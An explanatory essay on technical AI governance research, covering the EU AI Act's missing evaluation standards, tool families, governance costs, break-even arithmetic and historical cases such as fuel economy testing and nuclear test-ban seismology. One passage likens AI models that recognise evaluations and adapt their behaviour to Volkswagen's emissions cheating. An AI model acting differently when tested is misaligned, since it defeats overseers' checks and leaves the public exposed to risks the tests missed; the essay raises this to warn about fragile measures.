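# Technical research that lowers the cost of future AI governance

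## What is technical governance research, and which costs could it lower?

Technical AI governance research develops the tools needed to put rules for AI into practice. These tools test what an AI system can do, measure the computation used to build it, check a company's claims about it and trace its outputs. Some researchers build them before any law requires them, reasoning that a rule is more likely to pass, and to work afterwards, if companies can follow it cheaply and officials can check compliance without great effort.

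The European Union's AI Act contains a rule that came into force before the tools needed to follow it were ready. The rule, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers companies that provide, roughly, the most capable models that can handle many kinds of task. These companies must evaluate each model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

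But the EU has no official standard that defines the protocols. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in MLex, a regulatory news service, that the European Commission had postponed technical standards for these models and would first try out an existing code of practice, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. In May 2026 the Commission's *General FAQ* on standards still described drafting work only for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act.

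A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon has to pick the questions, decide how hard to push the model for answers, and settle which score is alarming. A rival may make all three choices differently, and both can claim in good faith to have followed the state of the art. The Act leaves room for this because, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out, a company may rely on a code of practice until a standard exists, or else show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". An official who receives the two companies' reports has no common scale on which to compare them.

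Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standardisation, gives several reasons why the standard is hard to write: the same input can produce different outputs, behaviour depends on training data, systems change over their lifetime, and evaluation practice is immature. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most risk-management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on the newer general systems for a standards committee to write down. Part of what Article 55 lacks must therefore come from research rather than legal drafting.

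### The definition and the map

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The definition excludes work that makes AI systems safer or more capable, except where that work supports governance. For example, giving outsiders a way to confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests is governance research, whereas training the model to refuse them is safety research. The field is roughly parallel to "regulatory technology" and "supervisory technology", which support financial regulation and oversight.

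Reuel and colleagues distinguish three purposes for technical work. It can identify where intervention is needed. For example, somebody who follows progress in AI video generation can predict the risk from faked footage and warn a government early. It can also inform a choice between policies, since whether registration works better than disclosure may depend on technical details. Finally, it can improve the policy options themselves. If auditors could evaluate a model reliably just by sending it queries, a government could order far more outside audits than it can now.

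This last purpose matters most for the cost of rules. In California, for example, technical doubts helped to remove a regulatory option. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts how the state's 2025 frontier AI law passed without several contested provisions of its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. One of them would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics had called this technically infeasible, and there was no accepted method for determining whether they were right.

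To organise the open problems, Reuel and colleagues cross six capacities with four targets. The capacities are things that people governing AI need to be able to do:

- Assessment means evaluating a system's capabilities, risks and effects on society.
- Access means getting at systems and data without unacceptable costs to privacy.
- Verification means checking claims about how a developer built a system and how it behaves.
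- Security means protecting the system's components from theft, tampering and unauthorised use.
- Operationalisation means turning a legal or ethical goal into a concrete technical requirement.
- Ecosystem monitoring means following how AI and its effects develop across the whole field.

The targets are data, compute (hardware and computing resources), models and algorithms, and deployment (use in the world). Pairing assessment, access, verification and security with each target gives sixteen cells, while operationalisation and monitoring span all four targets. Verification of compute, for example, covers proving where a chip is and what it has been running. The gap in Article 55 falls under assessment of models, but also involves a good deal of operationalisation.

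Many of the tools on the map are hypothetical, and Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the policies behind them are desirable. Some of the map's goals conflict, because wide access to a model can undermine its security. Hardware that reveals a secret training project could also be used to spy on people using their chips legitimately. Some problems, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, will mostly need political answers. Reuel and colleagues argue that technical progress makes governance more robust overall, but a catalogue of unsolved problems cannot establish that.

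### Five families of tools

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by running the program over data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The result depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and computing power to get the model's best performance. If elicitation is poor, the test can miss a dangerous capability.

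**Compute counting** measures the computation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

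**Hardware verification** makes chips and data centres produce evidence of how they are used. One form of evidence is an attestation, a signed statement from hardware about what it is or what it is running, which an outsider can check. Some attestations come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Another method is recomputation, in which a checker reruns part of a declared workload to see whether it gives the declared result.

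**Audit and interpretability tools** help outsiders examine a model. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights and internal activity. Interpretability is the set of methods for working out from that activity what a model represents and why it acts as it does.

**Provenance tools** provide checkable information about where a piece of content came from and how it has been altered. One example is a watermark, a signal in the output that a detector can find but people cannot perceive. Policymakers like the idea, but Reuel and colleagues doubt that current methods can do what policymakers want.

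### What a rule costs, and who pays

Governance cost is the total cost of a rule, and it has five parts. The most familiar is compliance cost, the work that falls on the regulated company. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of computer and communications firms. He argued that inconsistent state rules weigh most on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state altogether. Schruers has an interest in making this argument, but a heavier burden on small firms is plausible, because writing a safety plan costs a firm of fifty people about as much as a firm of five thousand. The argument applies less well to frontier AI rules that put their heaviest duties on companies with very large revenues.

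The regulator pays for measuring and enforcing. Evaluations are expensive to run at scale, as Reuel and colleagues note, and a common training dataset now fills tens of terabytes, so even storing and searching one takes substantial hardware. A tool may also shift costs from one party to another without reducing them. Under EU law, a product that follows an officially referenced standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", and the European Commission explains that the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities. The company's costs fall, but the authority must now show that something is wrong with the product, which could be more expensive than before if the standard is poor.

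A third cost is exposed secrets. SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) reproduces the Act's rule that authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, but a legal rule does not prevent theft. Exposure can also harm people outside the companies. Reuel and colleagues describe the case of LAION-5B, a dataset that lists the web addresses of images. If its maintainers deleted the addresses of illegal or harmful images and published the new list, anyone could compare it with the old one to find exactly those images, which would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

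Delay hurts developers and their customers when a release has to wait for a test, and the public when a rule has to wait for evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the second problem an evidence dilemma because governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

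Finally, governance can produce wrong verdicts, either false alarms (a harmless model fails) or misses (a dangerous one passes). A single crude measure can produce both. Reuel and colleagues call compute governance a blunt instrument and cite US controls on chip sales to China, which restricted a broad range of high-end chips. Yet Nvidia's A800 complied with the October 2022 limits, could still do complex AI work, and sold very well in China until the US government revised the rule a year later.

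The accuracy of a test matters so much when danger is rare because even a small error rate can make most alarms false. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and a test misclassifies one in ten of both the dangerous and the harmless models. It catches 18 of the dangerous models and misses 2, but it also fails 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 98 of its 116 alarms are false. A regulator can move the pass mark to reduce either misses or false alarms at the expense of the other, but needs a better test to reduce both at once.

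| Cost | Who bears it | Tools that aim to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | Developers, and customers through prices | Shared capability evaluations; compute counting, which shows early whether a duty applies |
| Measuring and enforcing | Regulators, and so taxpayers | Compute counting; hardware verification; audit tools; provenance tools |
| Exposed secrets | Developers, their users, and the public if dangerous information leaks | Trusted execution environments; audit tools that limit what the auditor sees |
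| Delay | Developers and customers before a release; the public before a rule | Ready-made evaluations and audit methods |
| Wrong verdicts | Developers and customers for false alarms; the public for misses | Better elicitation; interpretability; provenance tools |

The right-hand column lists goals, which can conflict. More thorough elicitation should reduce misses, but it takes more of the tester's time and computing budget, which adds to compliance cost and delay.

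### Where the law stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, frontier developers had binding duties in some places and none in others. According to the European Commission's summary in May, providers of models with systemic risk in the EU must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect their systems against attack. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties, and companies that don't sign it must meet them by other means. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding either, but the Commission says in its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models that it will base its enforcement on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act to simplify how it takes effect, is in force.

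The United States has no comprehensive federal statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new duties, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California worked around the missing standard by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The state therefore doesn't have to pick a test, but it needs people and tools good enough to check the tests companies choose.

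Federal arrangements are voluntary. They include a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September. The administration has also tried to override state laws, so far through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite that would displace only the weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the bill may change again.

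Utah has no rule requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A bill that would have created one cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Legal requirements also vary by tool. EU law already requires evaluation and compute counting, and Illinois law will require outside audits. None of the frontier duties above requires a chip to attest to what it has run. Nvidia announced in November that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips, but that requirement was part of the company's own measures for complying with export controls. A tool's value without a regulator is what it is worth to developers, customers, insurers, courts or governments when no rule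 requires its use. For now, much of hardware verification has only this kind of value.

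## Why build the tools before the rules?

A tool built for a rule that doesn't exist yet may never be used. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, the AI researcher Steinhardt (2026) argues that such tools are still worth building. He addresses people with strong technical skills who care about AI governance. If they work on safety inside an AI company, he argues, its leaders still set the priorities under commercial pressure. If they go into politics, they give up their main advantage and compete with experienced operators. He would rather they build technology that lets outsiders see more and lowers the cost of good practice.

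Steinhardt has a stake in this advice, because he works at Transluce, an organisation that builds such tools. Clark (2026) endorsed the essay in February in the newsletter *Import AI 446*. Clark has a similar stake, having built teams at the developer Anthropic to measure AI systems.

### Measurement and cost

Measurement can help a government plan. Steinhardt cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training compute grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run uses a tenth of a legal threshold will reach it in 17 to 20 months, so legislators can tell roughly when a duty will start to apply.

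Measurement can also put pressure on companies before any law does. Developers advertise their positions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, but there are no good public measures of how often a model flatters its users, deceives them or reinforces their delusions. Steinhardt expects that developers would compete on these measures too if buyers could compare the scores. Finally, measurement makes duties enforceable, which the AI Act's duties are not while each company chooses its own tests.

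The other half of Steinhardt's argument is that evaluations should get cheaper as more of them are done. METR, which tests how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. Its staff have to find out how people perform on the same tasks, run many trials with the model, and read the results to work out why it succeeded or failed. Steinhardt expects the costs of this work to follow Wright's law, under which each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by about the same percentage. He reports that Docent, Transluce's tool for speeding up this kind of analysis, has become cheaper and better as more people have used it.

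The savings predicted by Wright's law depend on volume. If each doubling cut the cost of an evaluation by 20%, a cut of about 90% would take ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times as many evaluations. With only a handful of frontier developers, most of that volume would have to come from ordinary businesses. Steinhardt concedes that these customers mostly want tests for toxic language, invented facts and compliance problems, rather than for deception over long tasks. He sees this as a reason to fund the harder tests now, as governments and early investors once did for solar power. Weak demand could also mean that the harder tests never sell in large enough numbers to become cheap.

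The essay's slogan, "we can't regulate what we can't measure", is too strong. A legislature can protect whistleblowers or order developers to publish safety plans without testing any models, and California has done both. But it needs a measurement to set a limit and catch the companies that exceed it. So the argument works best for rules that depend on a fact about a model, a chip or a piece of content. Steinhardt also claims that a practice becomes standard only once it is cheap and easy to repeat. That claim rests largely on cases from climate policy, food safety and COVID-19, which AI may not closely resemble.

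### AI that does the compliance work

AI progress could lower compliance costs without help from governance researchers. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, two authors who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation agree that AI agents will take over a growing share of compliance work. These systems, which carry out computer tasks on their own, could attack a new model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests on it, watch for incidents, file required reports and keep up with changes in the law.

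Some burdens would remain. An agent can't guard a data centre or replace human testers where a rule specifically requires them. It also can't shorten a fixed delay, such as a six-month wait before a company may release a model's weights.

The savings could still be large. The paper cites California's estimate that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's consumer privacy law. It also describes how technology made one rule cheaper than officials had expected, as falling renewable energy prices greatly reduced the cost of complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan. But compliance costs may not fall as a legislature expects, and companies pay the full cost until they do.

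The paper's solution is an **automatability trigger**, a clause that keeps a rule dormant until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its sample clause belongs to an imaginary bill that would fine anyone who exports certain models' weights without permission. The bill covers a model if its training used more than $10 million of compute and if it could give substantial help to an untrained person trying to engineer a pathogen. "Substantial" means raising the chance of success by 50% or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with what the same person could do using only the internet. Experts now assess this kind of help largely by hand, which a large firm can afford and a small one may not. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists which:

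- can tell whether the bill covers a given model;
- has a false positive rate of at most 1% and a false negative rate of at most 1%;
- is available to all affected firms on fair terms, at no more than $10,000 per model evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show how strict a trigger can be. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, cutting both error rates from 10% to 1% would reduce false alarms from 98 to about 10, and the test would usually catch all 20 dangerous models.

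Proving that a tool is this accurate would be hard. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. It isn't clear where these models would come from. The savings from automation would also be difficult to define and measure, as the paper concedes.

The sample clause also limits only the cost of finding out whether the bill applies, which it caps at $10,000. A company whose model is covered must still protect the weights and, if it wants to export them, apply for permission. The clause doesn't cap those costs, though the paper presents triggers as an improvement on compute thresholds, which ensure that rich companies bear the cost of compliance but don't limit it.

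If the trigger is written into law, software firms know there will be a market for the tool, but a developer that would rather stay unregulated has an incentive not to help build it. The paper warns that the trigger may also come too late, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before the AI that automates compliance. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen in 2028 and no tool met the four conditions until 2030, the bill would do nothing for two years. A legislature could add a fixed date on which the rule takes effect even if no tool meets the conditions, but companies would then lose their guarantee of low costs.

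Automated compliance also weakens part of the case for early research. If AI will make an evaluation cheap in three years, making it cheap today yields only three years of savings. Research stays useful longer if the automated tools will depend on it. The paper suggests building curated datasets, demonstrating prototypes on existing rules, and making advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Careful human-run tests would also help, since officials would need them to judge whether an automated evaluator is right.

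### Capacity now, restrictions later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that governments prepare to regulate AI while holding back from restrictive rules. It assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; that nobody knows what form the change would take; that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and that governments need years to prepare to provide it. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take a long time, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably start too late.

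Their programme is broader than Steinhardt's and includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies, and more money for public bodies that evaluate models. The UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and they consider even the UK institute's funding far too little. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent for AI governance, likewise calls for research to close the gap between the tools that regulation depends on and those that exist, and for more technical experts inside governing institutions. The experts are needed because tests save little money if officials can't interpret them.

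Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update quickly. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new statute, but an agency could have revised its own definition much faster.

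They go too far in arguing that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. The same reasoning would support nearly any project with some chance of helping, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for better evaluations or better chips. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a paper by the research organisation RAND that similarly recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody can yet tell which strategy is best.

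Building the tools first keeps options open, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is when to regulate. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader replied that deciding when to use the new capacity is harder than building it. Better measurements would help, but officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

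### When is the research worth its price?

A tool can change a legislature's decision by lowering the cost of a rule. In a hypothetical case, a proposed rule would bring $100 million in benefits and cost $150 million. A legislature that weighs the two rejects it, because society would lose $50 million. Researchers then develop a tool that cuts the cost to $60 million. The rule would now bring a net gain of $40 million, and the legislature passes it.

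The tool cut the rule's cost by $90 million, but it is worth only $40 million to society, because without it the legislature would not have passed the rule and nobody would have paid for it. If the legislature would have passed the rule regardless of cost, the tool would have been worth the full $90 million. So a cost-cutting tool is worth more when the rule would pass without it.

Nobody knows in advance whether a rule will come. Research that costs R is worth doing if

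pS + V > R

where p is the chance of regulation, S is the saving the tool brings if regulation comes, and V is its value without a regulator. Put another way, p must be greater than (R − V) / S. Suppose that the research costs $20 million and would save $200 million. If the tool has no other use, the chance of regulation must exceed 10%. If developers, customers or insurers would get $15 million of value from it anyway, regulation has to justify only the remaining $5 million, and the break-even chance falls to 2.5%. Once V exceeds $20 million, the research pays even if no legislature ever acts. V differs greatly from tool to tool.

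These numbers overstate the value of the research. The saving should include only what wouldn't have happened without it. If AI progress would have delivered half of the $200 million anyway, the break-even chance for a tool with no other use doubles to 20%. If there is also an even chance that the tool won't work, the break-even chance doubles again to 40%.

The formula also treats the chance of regulation as fixed, but Steinhardt thinks good tools make regulation more likely. In the earlier example, raising the chance of the rule by five percentage points would add $2 million of expected value, because the rule with the tool is worth $40 million. If the rule were harmful, making it more likely would lower the expected value.

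### Is politics the real obstacle?

Many people doubt that cost is what stops AI regulation. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of the gravest risks. Alfour originated a plan at the campaign group ControlAI to address one of them, human extinction from superintelligence. If he is right, most legislators don't know why they would need a cheaper test.

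Winter and Bullock supply some of the best evidence for this objection, although they don't use it that way. Cheaper evaluations wouldn't have saved any of three failed US proposals. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies didn't oppose the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock also observe that hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of AI models, yet a Senate bill to create a federal evaluation programme had no serious chance of passing. Utah's bill on safety plans also died after the White House objected.

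Steinhardt replies that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack measurements, cheap evaluations and well-specified options. The American cases above are hard to square with this, but the EU supports his point, because its evaluation duty is already law and the standard is missing. His better argument is about timing, because he expects AI to cause disruption that opens a window for new policy, probably sooner than many people think. A reliable test may take years to build, but the political mood can change in weeks. On this view, research that will mature later can be valuable even if regulation looks unlikely today.

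Political work and technical work also make each other more valuable. The formula multiplies p by S, so a campaign that doubles the chance of regulation doubles the expected saving from a tool. The more the tool would save, the more the campaign adds to that expected saving.

Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country. He doubts that the development of frontier systems can be controlled worldwide, partly because verification is harder than it was for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Political will can't remove that difficulty. If verification can't work, S is close to zero for any rule that depends on it. People who research hardware verification think the problem can be solved but hasn't been yet, and only working systems could show whether they are right.

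### The value of waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses the financial concept of a real option to defend delaying regulation. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that is unsure about demand for a new factory's products may do better to wait, even if building now looks profitable on average. Rinehart argues that regulators hold the same kind of option, since they can use their authority today or wait until they know more.

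Another invented example shows why waiting can be better. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million, which officials could not recover by repealing it. The rule brings $200 million of benefit if a suspected danger is real and $20 million if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. Acting now brings an average benefit of $110 million, for an expected net gain of $10 million. If officials wait a year and learn the truth, they can pay the $100 million only when the danger is real. They then have an even chance of gaining $100 million or nothing, for an expected net gain of $50 million. Waiting is therefore better by $40 million, less any harm that occurs during the year.

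Regulations are often hard to undo, which strengthens the case for building the tools first. Winter and Bullock agree that regulatory systems tend to persist, and they cite a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while regulators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and points to consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. He also admits that the regulator's freedom to wait burdens companies, which have to plan without knowing the rules.

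All this is a good argument against hasty rules, but it hardly applies to early research. In the example, waiting helps only because officials learn whether the danger is real. If nobody builds a way to find out, they face the same even odds a year later. A reliable test could be worth up to $40 million. Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which supports building better detectors.

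*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for businesses thinking of adopting AI. A firm that pays for a limited pilot learns something about how AI would work in its own organisation and can still decide against full adoption, whereas a firm that waits keeps its freedom but learns nothing. Governments differ from firms, but a trial evaluation or a voluntary audit could also let them learn before deciding on a rule, provided that the trial is cheap and doesn't implicitly commit them to one.

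The option argument also applies to the technology itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns both by using a technology and by waiting. Using it is risky because nobody can undo the technology, but waiting delays the benefits. The paper therefore favours adaptive limits on the speed of development. But it also concludes that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, since people learned a great deal from further scaling and more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The risk of irreversible harm favours regulating early, while the difficulty of repealing rules favours waiting, and theory alone can't settle which matters more without estimates of the size of each.

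### Tools that measure the wrong thing

An early tool may influence a rule because it is ready. Legislators who need a number may choose one that researchers already know how to produce, even if it has little to do with the harm they want to prevent. For example, a compute threshold is easy to write into law, but reasoning models have complicated the link between training compute and capability. *AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford, warns that proposed rules for AI are often technically or institutionally infeasible, or out of line with society's values. Precise measurement doesn't fix a badly chosen rule, and may lead people to trust it more than they should.

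Even a well-chosen measure can stop working once companies have a reason to score well on it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes how Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, and they can adapt without any engineer telling them to cheat. Test questions also leak into training data. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data had accidentally included parts of several standard benchmarks, which made the scores harder to interpret.

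In such cases a cheap tool can be worse than no tool. If it passes a dangerous model, the regulator relaxes its scrutiny, the company can cite its certificate, and the public bears the risk. The saving S in the break-even formula is then negative.

The essay recommends using several measures that check one another, employing evaluators with different incentives, and regularly reviewing whether each measure still tracks what it should. It also proposes a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or improve while real-world results don't. Definitions that an agency can update, which Winter and Bullock prefer, would help too.

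These precautions cost money, so an estimate of S should subtract that cost. They also need evidence, which is still scarce. The essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. Without good monitoring, nobody can tell whether a model that passed its tests behaves as well in use. Building a test early still gives researchers time to find its faults before a law depends on it, if somebody pays to monitor the models after release.

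## Have measuring tools brought rules in the past?

Steinhardt argues for building tools first, citing cases from other fields where he says a new way to measure a problem, or a cheap way to fix it, led to regulation. His examples include fuel economy standards for American cars, EU rules on methane from imported fuel, and the pasteurisation of milk. In all three, the technology came before the rule. But showing that the technology led to the rule also requires knowing why legislators acted when they did and whether they could have made the rule without it.

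### Fuel economy

A chassis dynamometer is a set of rollers that turns under a car's wheels and imitates the resistance of the road, so that testers can repeat the same drive with a stationary car. Congress enacted the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, and Steinhardt credits the dynamometer with making them possible.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already testing cars by then. It explained in an early mileage booklet that it ran the tests mainly to check exhaust pollution and worked out miles per gallon in the same programme. *Fuel Economy 1975 Models*, an engineering paper from 1974, used data from these tests to chart mileage back to model year 1957. According to EPA's *Gas Mileage Guide for New Car Buyers*, 1975 was the third model year with published figures. In August 1973, before that year's Arab oil embargo, the agency announced that it would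 ask manufacturers to voluntarily put mileage labels on new cars, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Gas Hog an Endangered Species?* (1973).

Hoffman, in *The Origins of CAFE*, gives a first-hand account of what happened next. He joined the Senate Commerce Committee as a staff scientist in 1974, when the embargo had cut off about a third of US oil imports and drivers were occasionally getting into fist fights at the pumps. He first looked into rationing, for which the government had even printed coupons, but it was politically unacceptable. He and officials at the Federal Energy Administration then split the fuel used by cars into three factors:

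annual fuel use = number of cars × miles driven per car × gallons used per mile

Limiting the number of cars was also unacceptable. Reducing the miles driven meant raising the price of petrol, which Hoffman would have preferred. But the House of Representatives voted down successive tax increases of 3.5 cents, 3 cents, and so on down to half a cent. The remaining option was to reduce the petrol cars used per mile. The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 21, despite strong opposition from the car industry.

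Hoffman doesn't mention the dynamometer. He may have taken it for granted because the measuring problem had already been solved. The embargo made Congress act, and Congress's dislike of petrol taxes pushed it towards fuel economy, but the existing test made that choice much easier to write into law. The U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* requires EPA to measure cars by the procedures it used for model year 1975, or by others that give comparable results. It also requires EPA to combine this work with emissions tests where practicable, so regulators got their fuel measurements with little extra effort.

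Congress still had to decide what to do with the measurements. The Senate wanted an average of 28 miles per gallon by 1985 and the House wanted 27.5. Hoffman advised accepting the lower figure, because the House's way of calculating the average was slightly stricter and would save more fuel. The statute now requires dividing each model's sales by its mileage, adding up the results, and dividing the total number of cars by that sum. If half of a company's cars do 20 miles per gallon and half do 30, this formula gives 24 rather than the simple average of 25.

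Building the law around a ready-made test made the compliance test hard to change. EPA later had to investigate suggestions that its figures significantly overstated cars' fuel economy on the road. The agency updated the test behind the labels that buyers see, but the law ties the compliance test to the old method. E&E News' *Want to know your car's true mileage?* reports a resulting 20% gap between the two tests.

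Good measurement also did not keep the standard strict. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Driving to 54.5 MPG* (2011) reports that the regulator held the requirement at 26 miles per gallon at the industry's urging, then restored it to 27.5 in 1989. The standards then stayed almost unchanged through model year 2011, according to DieselNet's *USA*. The test was available throughout those years, but the political pressure from the embargo had gone.

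### Methane and milk

Satellites with infrared sensors can trace a methane leak to a particular site. Steinhardt reports that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and he credits the satellites with leading the EU to require satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. The timing is consistent with this, since satellites were already finding leaks when the EU adopted its methane regulation in 2024. But the import rules rely mainly on producers' own monitoring and reporting, which satellites can help to check. The EU's leverage over gas fields in other countries comes from being a large customer that can set conditions on what it buys, since satellite images give it no authority there.

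Pasteurisation is a remedy rather than a measuring tool, so it tests the claim about cost. In Steinhardt's account, subsidised milk depots proved there was a market for safe milk, commercial investment then made it cheap, and mandatory standards greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Louis Pasteur developed the heating process in the 1860s, but Chicago, the first large American city to require it for milk, did so only in 1908. City officials also had to accept that milk carried disease, and they needed inspectors. Still, the cost argument is more convincing here than for fuel economy, because a rule that made milk too expensive for poor families would have been hard to defend. However, Steinhardt gives only the sequence of events, not why city councils voted as they did.

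### Seismology and the nuclear test ban

The attempt to ban nuclear tests is a harder case for his theory, because the measuring tool became good enough and the rule still didn't follow for decades. In 1958, amid public alarm about fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years and began to negotiate a permanent ban. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a history of cooperation between rival powers, the problems in the talks included doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

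Foreign governments could detect most nuclear tests in the atmosphere or the ocean fairly easily. They could detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how experts hoped to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations should first move down. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

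The size of the monitoring network depended on how small an explosion it had to detect. American experts calculated that identifying 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 unexplained events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Somebody would have to visit the sites of these events, and the Soviet government saw such visits as an opportunity for spying.

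At first, more research made agreement harder. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions, but the true number turned out to be about zero. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, though a US government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

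Even the unit of measurement was treacherous. In 1960 the Americans proposed to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted that limit on condition that all sides also suspended smaller tests. American experts converted magnitude (m) into explosive yield in kilotons (Y) with the formula

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

which makes 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock was different. An apparently equal limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

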